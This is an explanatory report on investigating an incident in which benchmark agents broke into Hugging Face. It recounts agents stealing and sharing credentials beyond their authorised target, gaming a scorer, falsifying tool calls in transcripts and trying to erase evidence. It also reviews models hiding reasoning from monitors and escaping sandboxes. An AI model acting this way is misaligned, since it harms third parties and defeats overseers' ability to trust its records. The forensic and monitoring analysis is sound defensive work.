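Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that many of them did not need an answer key. Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag captured by the wrong route. They wanted to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not actually read transcripts, and the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting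 the flags they had.

The attack on Hugging Face was therefore pointless even by the agents' own standards. An investigator who assumed the intruder was well informed would have looked for something the attack could achieve, and would probably have missed this explanation.

To measure the motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyze the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on July 11. An agent could have more than one motive.

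| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

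In the analysis that assigned each agent one main reason, the reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. These figures are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the activity. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 had noticed a restricted dataset of another model's CyberGym runs and asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Records of earlier runs might contain solutions, clues about scoring or both, so downloading them could serve either aim.

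Many agents had no precise plan. The first agent to run commands on a Hugging Face server was looking for logs of earlier attempts at its task. It wrote, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." PHASEONE[big] speculated that Hugging Face's systems might supply the programs ExploitGym agents had to attack, which would let it swap in easier ones. It seemed to drop the idea after other agents found no such connection.

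The theft of solutions therefore accurately describes what many agents would have accepted, but it doesn't explain why they still wanted more after they had the flags. Wijk and colleagues have better evidence on that point, even if one doubts the 60%. Protecting the test data would be an obvious remedy if the agents were after solutions, but it would not have removed their main motive if they were trying to satisfy a scorer that did not exist.

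The transcripts also record what the agents wrote about their own conduct. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one continued the attack after writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such text may not reflect what drives a model, but investigators of human intruders rarely have anything comparable to test their inferences against.

### What the target's records could have shown

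When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it could describe the entry through a malicious dataset, the theft of credentials and the spread through its clusters, but it gave no motive. The inference that the motive involved test solutions appeared on July 27, after OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been taking a hacking test.

Hugging Face's server logs alone could have shown an interest in benchmarks of hacking ability. The agents had downloaded CyberGym's private file and, according to Swarm traces, searched the company's internal Slack for information about their evaluation. But someone who wanted unreleased hacking research, or a competitor after private test data, might have done much the same. The logs from the hijacked machine helped to distinguish the agents from such intruders, because Hugging Face could match some of the logged actions to submissions in the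 evaluation. Hugging Face saw part of the attacker's workflow, which Immersive Labs argues is the one thing a defender never sees, only because it recovered logs from somebody else's machine.

Restraint is even harder to infer from the target's logs. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agents sent destructive commands to the cloud service only as dry runs, which simulate an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may be right, since one transcript shows an agent with a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines deciding against it for ethical reasons, though it kept using its stolen credentials. But a dry run also reveals whether a credential has permission for the real action, and the log entry would be the same whether the agent was avoiding damage or testing its access.

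### Two attacks that people directed

The espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 (C0062 in MITRE's listing) left similar traces for a very different reason. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002. According to Guru and colleagues, the group ran Claude Code on a machine set up for security testing and connected it to freely available hacking tools. Claude could then run the tools itself, read the results and decide what to try next. It explored networks, broke in, spread to other machines and copied data out, and the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that the AI handled 90% of the tactical work.

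Guru and colleagues considered GTG-1002's range of techniques ordinary, but thought the group was dangerous because it chained the stages together with little human involvement. The same could be said of the agents at Hugging Face. But people chose GTG-1002's targets, wanted the data, and lied to the model to get its help. The model's written reasoning might therefore describe the purpose sincerely but falsely, for example as a security test that the target had ordered. Chain of thought can at best show what the agent was trying to do. When a person is directing the agent, investigators also need that person's instructions and some idea of whether the claims in them were true.

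Anthropic had those instructions because the group used its service. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, the attackers would have held the equivalent of the lab's records. On July 16, Hugging Face considered the possibility that its own intruder had run a model this way. If that had been true, there would have been no developer to ask for transcripts.

In the second case, an outside observer attributed the activity to an agent. On May 10, 2026, researchers at the security company Sysdig recorded a break-in through a flaw in Marimo, a tool for writing and running code in a browser. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* summarizes their account. The intruder took two cloud credentials from the machine and used them from 11 different internet addresses. It then retrieved a key to another machine and copied out a database, all in under an hour. AI CERTs reports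 that switching among the 11 addresses took 22 seconds. Sysdig described everything after the initial entry as "AI-agent-led".

Speed and rapid changes of address make a person at a keyboard unlikely, but a conventional script could produce both. To tell an agent from a script, investigators need evidence that the intruder responded sensibly to something a script's author could not have planned for, such as an unfamiliar database layout. Even good evidence of this would not show whether a person had ordered the theft. Sysdig's case looks like a directed attack because the intruder went for credentials and a database, which thieves commonly want, but that is again an inference from what was missing afterwards. An agent had already run the later stages of an attack in the GTG-1002 case, eight months before Sysdig's, although Zero Hunt suggests that Sysdig's was the first in the wild.

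### Whether only speed and autonomy are new

Some security specialists think these differences matter less than they seem. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online threats, argues that the techniques at Hugging Face were mundane. It says any defender would recognize a sequence in which exposed credentials and unknown software flaws lead to a production database, and that the novelty is "the speed and autonomy of the operator". Kaspersky agrees that the agent invented nothing new. Sophos goes further and says it matters surprisingly little whether the attacker is a human or an AI.

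The SANS article is largely right that the agents' moves resembled those of human intruders. The agents stole credentials, raised their permissions and went from machine to machine, and the same defenses would have stopped them. Finding previously unknown flaws in the package repository took skill, but people find such flaws too. OpenAI's models had solved 78% of ExploitGym's tasks at least once, though some of those solutions may have come from cheating. That weakens the article's case for playing down the agents' ability, which is that the strongest models solve only about 10 to 20% of tasks on benchmarks like ExploitGym.

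Speed describes the agents' behavior only loosely. Sysdig's intruder was fast, but the agents at Hugging Face spent half a day on one step and made up for it by working in large numbers. Autonomy explains more, because nobody had to approve the attack or even know about it. Neither speed nor autonomy explains why hundreds of runs repeated one another's work, why a replacement could pick up an unfinished project from a file, or why the intruders wrote down a motive that their actions did not reveal.

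The SANS article advises defenders, who can close the same security holes whether one agent or 700 came through them. OpenAI, however, was also running the agents. Its repairs in early July were sound against an intruder who has to find another way in, but it then started new agents on the same benchmark, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

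## Rebuilding the sequence of events

Hundreds of agents worked on the Hugging Face attack at once, each at its own stage, and they left traces on machines run by several companies. To reconstruct the sequence, investigators follow much the same procedure as for a human intruder. They collect the sources, convert the timestamps to a common time scale, split the records into events, link events that share an identifier, group them, and check the resulting sequence against a source they did not use to build it.

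### From records to events

Part of collecting the sources is noting what period each one covers, because a gap in a log looks the same as inactivity. The actions that Hugging Face recovered start at 02:28 on July 9, but OpenAI's agents had already reached the public internet on July 8. Anyone who took the first recovered action as the start of the incident would have dated it too late.

To align two clocks, investigators look for an event that both machines recorded. Suppose a request left a sandbox at 04:38:10 according to the sandbox's log, and reached a server at 04:39:40 according to the server's log. Requests normally cross the internet in well under a second, so the server's clock is about 90 seconds ahead of the sandbox's, and investigators subtract 90 seconds from the server's times. They repeat the comparison at several points because clocks drift, and they keep the original times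 in case the correction is wrong.

Investigators can also check whether the order of events makes sense. In the data of Wijk and colleagues, one agent seemed to have tampered with its own record before the message board existed, much earlier than any similar case. They concluded that the transcript was out of order, their estimate of the time was far off, or the agent had not tampered with anything.

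The next step is to rewrite each record as an event with five fields: time, actor, action, object and result. The result is easy to leave out, but omitting it can badly distort a count. Wijk and colleagues built one database of messages from the agents' transcripts and found about 110,000 that seemed distinct, although the board itself held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. They attributed most of the excess to messages that agents had tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long, which appeared in the transcripts but not on the board.

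Investigators then link events through identifiers that appear in more than one record, such as a process number, an account name, a credential or a file's hash. Process numbers are less reliable because operating systems reuse them. Shared logins also have limits. According to OpenAI, many of its research runs used the same login for the package repository until early July, so that login could tie an action to the research environment but not to a particular agent. A long random credential is more distinctive because two people won't create the same one by chance, although more than one person could steal it.

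To make the list of events short enough to read, investigators group repeated attempts, then combine the groups into phases such as entry or the search for passwords. Grouping requires some interpretation, so they should keep the ungrouped events for anyone who wants to divide them differently.

### Provenance graphs

Investigators use a provenance graph to trace which events made others possible, which a timeline does not show. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its edges are actions, each with a direction and a time. If a program reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the program because the data moved that way. For agents, investigators can treat each run as a process and each board message as a file.

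Here are five events from the case in simplified form. Agent A is the one that called itself 38148c on the board.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Actor | Action | Object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 10, 09:41 | Agent A | Read | A public dataset | Found credentials for Hugging Face accounts |
| 2 | July 11, about 04:38 | Agent A | Uploaded | A malicious dataset | Hugging Face accepted it |
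| 3 | July 11, 04:38 | Hugging Face server | Read | That dataset, then the server's own files | Returned production credentials |
| 4 | Within half an hour | Agent A, or one that repeated its method | Posted | A board message with a production credential | Other agents could read it |
| 5 | Later | Agent B | Used | The posted credential | Obtained credentials for cloud storage |

The main path runs from the malicious dataset to the server, to the agent that posted the credential, to the message, to agent B, and to the cloud credentials. An investigator can trace the theft of the cloud credentials back along this path to the dataset upload. The investigator can also follow the path forward from the production credential to list everything accessed with it, which is also the list of things to repair. Each event on a path must occur no earlier than the one before it. If agent B had used the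 credential at 04:00, before the message was posted, it would have had to get the credential somewhere else.

Hugging Face's logs could cover events 2, 3 and 5, but they would not contain event 4. They would show one user uploading a dataset and a separate request using a credential from the server's files. The credential connects the upload to the request. The request's IP address would not help much, because OpenAI reports that agent B sent it through an unrelated service that takes screenshots of web pages.

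The link between events 1 and 2 is an inference. Uploading a dataset requires an account, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen agents successfully create one. Agent A therefore probably used a stolen account, most likely one it had found the day before. The account name on the upload would confirm or rule this out. Investigators should mark inferred links so that readers don't mistake them for recorded ones.

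If the graph shows the message board as a single node, it will link every agent that wrote on the board to every agent that read it later, and hundreds of agents will seem to have influenced each other. Each message needs its own node, with an edge to an agent only if that agent opened the message. Even this can exaggerate influence, since an agent that lists the board's contents takes in thousands of messages but may act on only two.

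### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), relies mainly on agent logs from the hijacked CyberGym machine. According to the summary that Schneier reprints, the company's investigators matched the logged actions to command-line instructions and evaluation submissions. They then compared the actions with Hugging Face's platform logs, especially those of the machines that process datasets.

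Much of this material was unreadable at first because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets, and that Hugging Face recovered four times as many after reproducing the encryption key. A team that stopped after the first search would have missed credentials it needed to replace. Hugging Face used AI models for much of the decoding and sorting, and said in its July 16 disclosure that they did in hours what usually takes days.

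A companion page, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, replays the attack and puts the exact number of recovered actions at 17,613, which matches the total of noze's daily figures. The roughly 6,280 clusters average 2.8 actions each, so clustering still left far too many items to read as a story. Hugging Face therefore also divided the attack into nine phases and two stages, the first outside its systems and the second inside. The page lists when each phase was first and last seen, so phases can overlap. Some agents were still trying to get in while others were already collecting passwords.

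The reconstruction is strongest for commands that passed through the hijacked machine. If an agent reached Hugging Face another way, investigators had to find its activity in the platform logs without a matching command from the attacker's side.

Swarm traces offers a partial check from a separate source. The researchers reconstructed scripts by following chains of shortened web links, each of which held a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. One chain produced a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another mentioned OpenAI's package repository, which suggested whose agents had written them. The keys to some encrypted fragments were in other chains. The researchers scanned millions of links over about two weeks.

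These payloads match Hugging Face's own, and because the two teams recovered them from different places, the match is good evidence that both decoded the material correctly. It is weaker evidence that Hugging Face's list of actions is complete, because a stored script may have run many times or never. For the same reason, the 80,000 payloads in Swarm traces do not contradict the 17,613 actions.

### Tracing messages to their writers and readers

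Wijk and colleagues had material from inside OpenAI but no logs from Hugging Face. They used the agents' messages to work out how the runs were connected.

On July 20, OpenAI copied the storage area that held the main board. The copy contained about 20 million files and directories, of which roughly 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". The agents probably chose that prefix because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put "zz" at the top. Wijk and colleagues used text patterns to sort these entries. About 87% were pieces of files. From these pieces, they identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. They also found about 63,000 ordinary messages. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like intentional communication, though most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat.

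The transcripts came in two partly overlapping batches. OpenAI picked the first, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The later batch had 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. For this batch, OpenAI selected ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 whose transcripts contained the board's location followed by "zz". An outsider can judge what this simple rule would miss much more easily than what a search for suspicious signs would miss.

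The investigators found a message's writer by searching the transcripts for the tool call that created it. They found its readers by looking for agents that had received the message in a tool result and used it. Each match connects two runs through a message, a link that Hugging Face's logs could not supply.

Tracing also corrected some early misunderstandings. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They were also unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. With the fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer, and found that each name usually referred to one agent, apart from some cases of mistaken identity.

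To do this on a larger scale, they had an AI model pick out the five most important messages written and the ten most important messages read in each context window, the text a model can take in at once. They then matched the two lists. This let them follow projects across many agents, but it could not reveal missing transcripts because it only covered messages in the transcripts they had.

Some links between events remained guesses. When agent 38148c found the Hugging Face credentials, its reasoning included the words "Need immediately report to MARB". Wijk and colleagues infer that an agent called MARB051 probably assigned the search, but by then they had left OpenAI's offices and could not check. The wording would also fit if 38148c only knew who was collecting such finds.

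### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them.

They looked for moments when an agent learned the actual time, for example by asking the computer for the date or by receiving a web page with a fresh time in its header. Sometimes they also used the recorded time of the agent's first post on the board. Between two such fixed points, they assumed that every step in the transcript took equally long. If step *a* happened at time T(a) and step *b* at time T(b), the estimate for a step *k* between them is

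T(k) = T(a) + (k − a) / (b − a) × (T(b) − T(a)).

Suppose an agent sees 10:00 at step 200 and 10:10 at step 240. Step 220 is halfway between them, so its estimated time is 10:05. But if the last step took eight minutes and the others about three seconds each, step 220 happened at about 10:01. The estimates would still put the steps within this run in the right order, but they could reverse the order of events from different runs.

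The investigators tested the method on about 139,000 known times by hiding one at a time, estimating it from its neighbors and measuring the error. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours.

The test makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and hiding one usually leaves another close by. Long stretches without known times, where errors are likely to be largest, have little effect on the result. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, 10 of which lay between known times. The estimates for those 10 were within a few minutes, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to judge the worst cases. Wijk and colleagues think most errors are small but some times, especially near the start or end of a run, may be wrong by hours.

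The estimates are therefore accurate enough to chart activity per hour, but not to decide which of two agents had an idea first when their estimated times are a minute apart. What each agent had read is better evidence of the order. In one case, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox about seven minutes after the mailbox was created, then made its own on the same pattern. Even if both times were wrong, the second agent had clearly seen the first mailbox before copying it.

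### What the coverage test can show

A sequence can look complete and still lack most of the agents. To estimate how many were missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for whoever had written each one.

On their second visit, the investigators found that 15 of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the writers of only three of these in the roughly 285 transcripts they had then. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated that the true share was roughly 30%, allowing for some missed matches. These results led to the larger set of transcripts.

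With that set, the investigators drew another 100 messages, from July 7 to 13. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more they found the likely agent but not the action, and for one they found nobody. (The categories in their published breakdown add up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.)

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about the remaining messages. If investigators find a share *p* of *n* sampled messages, the usual formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when *p* is close to 1. For 98 out of 100 it gives 95.3% to 100.7%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

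(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 98 out of 100, it gives about 93% to 99%. The same formula gives these intervals for the actual tests:

| Transcripts searched | What the searchers found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, by Wijk and colleagues | Writers of 3 out of 15 messages about the attack | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| First set, by OpenAI | Writers of 6 out of the same 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
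| First set, larger sample by OpenAI | Writers of about 75 out of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Full set | Agent behind 99 out of 100 messages | 99% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| Full set | Exact action behind 93 out of 100 | 93% | 86.3% to 96.6% |

The sample of 15 was too small to settle how much the first set lacked. Based on OpenAI's more thorough search of it, the set could have covered anywhere from a fifth to nearly two thirds of the messages. Only the larger sample of about 300 established that most of the activity was missing. For the full set, Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents produced "well over 95%" of the relevant board activity. That is the most likely reading of 99 out of 100, but the sample alone does not quite rule out a figure slightly below 95%. They put the share of activity present in the transcripts at a bit over 90%, because many transcripts have gaps. A separate estimate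 for one cause of those gaps, resets of the agents' containers, was 3 to 4%, which is consistent with that share.

Both figures are shares of messages, which are a poor guide to the number of agents. About 1,200 agents wrote some 63,000 messages, or roughly 50 each. An agent that wrote 50 had about a 92% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 messages. If 1% of messages have no known writer, those 630 or so messages could come from one agent that posted very often, a dozen average ones or hundreds that posted once. An agent that read the board and joined the attack without posting could not appear in the test. The test also can't show that the missing part is unimportant, since a single missing run could have taken a decisive step.

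The test is also somewhat circular. OpenAI chose the 1,196 transcripts because they contained the board's location and the "zz" prefix, and the sampled messages all came from that location and had that prefix. Any agent that wrote such a message would almost certainly have the same text in its transcript. The test is therefore a good check that OpenAI's search worked and that the company handed over what it found, but it provides little evidence about agents that took part in the attack through other channels.

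### Joining lab-side and target-side records

Even complete transcripts would leave out much of what happened at Hugging Face, and its logs could not explain everything that arrived there. The two sets of records fit together like this:

| Event | Lab-side records | Target-side records |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds credentials in a public dataset | The discovery and the agent's reasoning | At most an ordinary download |
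| Agents share a production credential | The message, its writer and its readers | Only the later use of the credential |
| A script runs on a Hugging Face server | The script and whatever it printed | The files and services that the script touched |
| Agents read an internal database | The data that came back to them | Whether they changed anything and how much data left |
| Many agents stop early on July 12 | The simultaneous end of their runs | A drop in activity with no visible cause |
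| Hugging Face locks the agents out on July 13 | Credentials that stop working | The decision to revoke them |

Investigators depend most on evidence from the target to establish the limits of the damage. noze reports that the agents read an internal Hugging Face database but never wrote to it, and that network traffic records rule out a bulk copy. Establishing this from transcripts would require one for every agent involved. Hugging Face also compared its published software packages with their expected hashes and found that they matched.

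Neither company could combine the records until someone noticed that they were related. According to Willison, the clue was a request from OpenAI to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

The matching credentials were weaker evidence of a connection than usual because the agents had found theirs on the open internet, where other intruders could have found them too. The matching network name and storage account made the case much stronger, since an unrelated thief using the same leaked password would have had little reason to leave behind the name of OpenAI's internal package repository and use the same outside storage account.

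Once investigators have joined the records, they have to count each command only once, even if it appears in an agent's transcript, the hijacked machine's log and Hugging Face's platform logs. They also have to keep all three records of it, because discrepancies between them are informative.

The published accounts still disagree on two points. The first is whether the July 10 discovery involved 14 credentials or two. OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues may be counting different things, such as all the credentials in the dataset and only those the agent had tested by a certain point. A list with one event per credential would settle this. The second concerns Hugging Face's code. noze writes that the company's review found no unauthorized commits (saved changes to code) or branches, but both noze and Wijk and colleagues describe an agent proposing a change to a private repository. Such a proposal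 requires a commit on some branch, so the review presumably covered only changes that had entered the product.

The lockout is one of the better-corroborated events in the sequence. Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on July 13, and Wijk and colleagues found agents in the transcripts losing their access at that time. But Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details of the agents' route through Hugging Face's internal systems, so their agreement with the companies on those details adds no further evidence.

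## Missing, altered and unreliable records

Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined are missing some of the agent's actions, and at least 96 contain tool calls that did not happen as written. Even when the text of an agent's reasoning is complete and genuine, it may leave out what led the model to act. Investigators can still use such records, but the conclusions they can draw depend on how the records are flawed.

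### Gaps in the transcripts

Resets of the agents' containers caused some of the gaps. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and removed the latest part of its transcript, but its posts on the message board remained. One agent found messages that it had evidently written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues calculated from the timing of the resets that the transcripts are missing 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. They think the share of activity lost was lower, around 3 to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outsiders cannot check this estimate.

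Other transcripts stop too early. In three cases, a message appeared on the board after its likely writer's transcript had ended. The delays were 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours. A background script sent the last of these messages, so the agent's container was still running. The agent probably was too, although the container may have kept running after the agent stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know how many transcripts have this defect, which makes endings hard to interpret. If a transcript stops mid-task, the agent may have crashed, someone may have stopped it, or the recording may have failed. The transcript of PHASEONE[big], which directed hundreds of other agents, ends shortly after it lost interest in Hugging Face, and the investigators did not establish why.

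The missing few percent of activity matters more because the losses were not random. The resets came in waves, with one late on July 9 and two larger ones during the night before the first Hugging Face server disclosed its files. Wijk and colleagues also found weak evidence that agents' experiments with falsifying tool calls led to some of the resets. If so, the missing parts are more likely than the rest to contain misconduct. Some agents tried to cause resets deliberately, and at least one considered doing so to remove evidence from its transcript. None seems to have succeeded, but the investigators infer this mainly from how often the agents failed, and a successful reset could have erased the record of the attempt.

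Besides the main board, agents exchanged messages and files through the earlier board in the package repository, an outside storage service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages within the repository. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Their searches of the transcripts suggest that the outside services, which the estimate does not cover, carried only a small part of the traffic.

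The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, saw only one transcript from before July 6 and no copy of the board that agents were using in June. OpenAI told them that switching to a rebuilt repository had erased the board's messages. According to OpenAI, responders had preserved the old repository's storage the day before, so the messages may survive. The investigators had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps between June 26 and July 6.

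These problems have little effect on findings about what agents commonly did, but they matter more for claims that something never happened. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Almost a tenth of the board activity is missing from the transcripts, so they could have missed a single warning, though whoever received it would probably have a record.

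### Falsified tool calls

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, which they expected the scorer to read. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%.

At first the agents could only add false text to a real result. Later they could replace the whole result, or make the transcript show one command while the computer executed another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the result "SPOOFTEST". All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests like this one. Where agents gave a reason, they said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not human reviewers.

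The agents apparently did not try to falsify their chains of thought, which often described the tampering. The transcripts also show the preparations for it. In the falsified calls, the agent read the same false text that went into its transcript, not the real result. Because the transcript accurately records what the agent read, investigators can still use it to explain the agent's next decision, but they need other evidence of what the command did.

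The count of 96 is a minimum. Wijk and colleagues' first search for deception missed the falsified calls, and a later search for tampering still missed some, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the board. Other falsifications may have been good enough to leave no detectable trace. The investigators doubt this because they would expect to see attempts of intermediate quality as well, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable for the period up to July 13, when agents were publishing their methods to one another. It is weaker for July 19, when agents had far more control over OpenAI's systems, and the investigators had no transcripts from those runs.

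Agents also wanted to remove existing entries from their transcripts, especially the first appearance of a flag they had obtained illegitimately. Many edited log files inside their containers. OpenAI recorded the transcripts by another mechanism, so the edits did not affect them, as most agents suspected. Wijk and colleagues found no case up to July 13 of an agent changing an existing entry in the real transcript.

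### Whether OpenAI's account conflicts with this

OpenAI also reports that models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders [scorers] or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, write that agents did alter outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the researchers.

The two reports agree about existing entries: neither found that any had been successfully changed. They also agree about falsified tool calls if the graders and monitors use a different record showing the real commands and results, but OpenAI does not describe one. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have used transcripts like theirs. If so, the scorer would have received the false results, and the two reports' statements conflict.

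OpenAI may also mean that its logs correctly stored whatever the tools returned. The statement would then be true, but it wouldn't help anyone trying to find out what a command did. An oversight is unlikely, because OpenAI reviewed a draft based on the new findings about a week before both reports came out.

The published evidence does not settle the matter. OpenAI could settle it by showing how a tool call from one of the 96 transcripts appears in the logs its monitors use. Until it does, investigators should not assume that an unaltered version exists.

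### What a chain of thought can prove

A chain of thought is good evidence of what an agent knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," so its later conduct can't be explained as a misreading of its task's limits. A chain of thought is also useful evidence of what an agent planned, but agents don't always carry out their plans. Agent 49903 prepared a script apparently meant to get around the scorer, decided the script might make its own task fail, and deleted it minutes before submitting.

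An agent's admission of cheating is stronger evidence than its innocent explanation. The agents wrote openly about cheating even though they thought a scorer would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents expected the scorer to ignore their reasoning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may never have learned to guard what they write there. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans has weaker support, because it depends partly on what the agents did not write.

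Even a single word can be ambiguous. One agent preferred a piece of code because it would look less suspicious. According to the AI model that analyzed the transcript, the agent was trying to get past an automated filter, though "suspicious" could also suggest an attempt to deceive a person. Such wording is harder to check in the public report because OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The other excerpts are paraphrases, some of which the investigators mark as uncertain.

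The absence of a motive in the logs proves little, because models can reason without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

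The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that, without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Mathematics is an imperfect guide to break-ins, but deciding to hide something takes far less thought than a 40-minute problem, so older models could probably have done that without writing it down too. Newer models can also leave much more of their planning unwritten.

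AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. That is somewhat reassuring about the July transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). However, AISI gives no figure for how often models conceal their reasoning in ordinary use, without such instructions.

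The trend will probably continue, because ordinary improvements to models seem to contribute to it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse at it. That November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It also found that models that predict text better before this later training can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model's ability to reason silently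 does not show that it did so in a particular case.

Investigators would still lose a lot by ignoring the written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors reading the chain of thought detect misbehavior better than those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning usually makes detection easier. In AISI's newer tests of an action-only monitor, 45% of the escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted in the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of them. Investigators working after an incident have more time than a live monitor and know what they are looking for, so they should miss less. But if the written reasoning becomes less informative, they will depend more on an accurate record of the actions.

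### Making later changes visible

The first protection is to write the record somewhere the agent cannot reach. Agents freely edited the log files inside the containers, while the transcripts stored elsewhere remained unchanged. The recording program should also have its own login, so that an agent that takes over the sandbox does not gain control of the log.

Append-only storage adds a second protection because it accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Any correction has to be a new entry. An administrator may still be able to switch the restriction off, and agents repeatedly gained administrator rights over a shared service in July, so the log needs different administrators from the systems it covers.

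Hash chaining does not prevent changes but makes them detectable. The log stores a hash with each entry, calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || entry_i)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, each entry has a two-digit code, the starting value is h_0 = 00, and H is the remainder after division by 97. Suppose someone later changes entry 2 from "read the password file" (code 58) to "read the manual" (code 21).

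| Entry | Original content | Code | Original hash | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the files | 12 | H(0012) = 12 | H(0012) = 12 |
| 2 | Read the password file | 58 | H(1258) = 94 | H(1221) = 57 |
| 3 | Logged in | 34 | H(9434) = 25 | H(5734) = 11 |

If the person changes only entry 2 and not its hash, the stored hash of 94 no longer matches the recalculated 57. If they also replace 94 with 57, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the stored hash is 25 but the recalculated one is now 11. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can correct that hash too. The chain is then consistent, and an investigator can detect the change only by comparing the final hash with an earlier copy, 25, saved elsewhere. The same comparison would reveal the deletion of entry 3, which leaves a valid chain of two entries.

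With only 97 possible hashes, a forger could easily find a false log with the same final hash as the original. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

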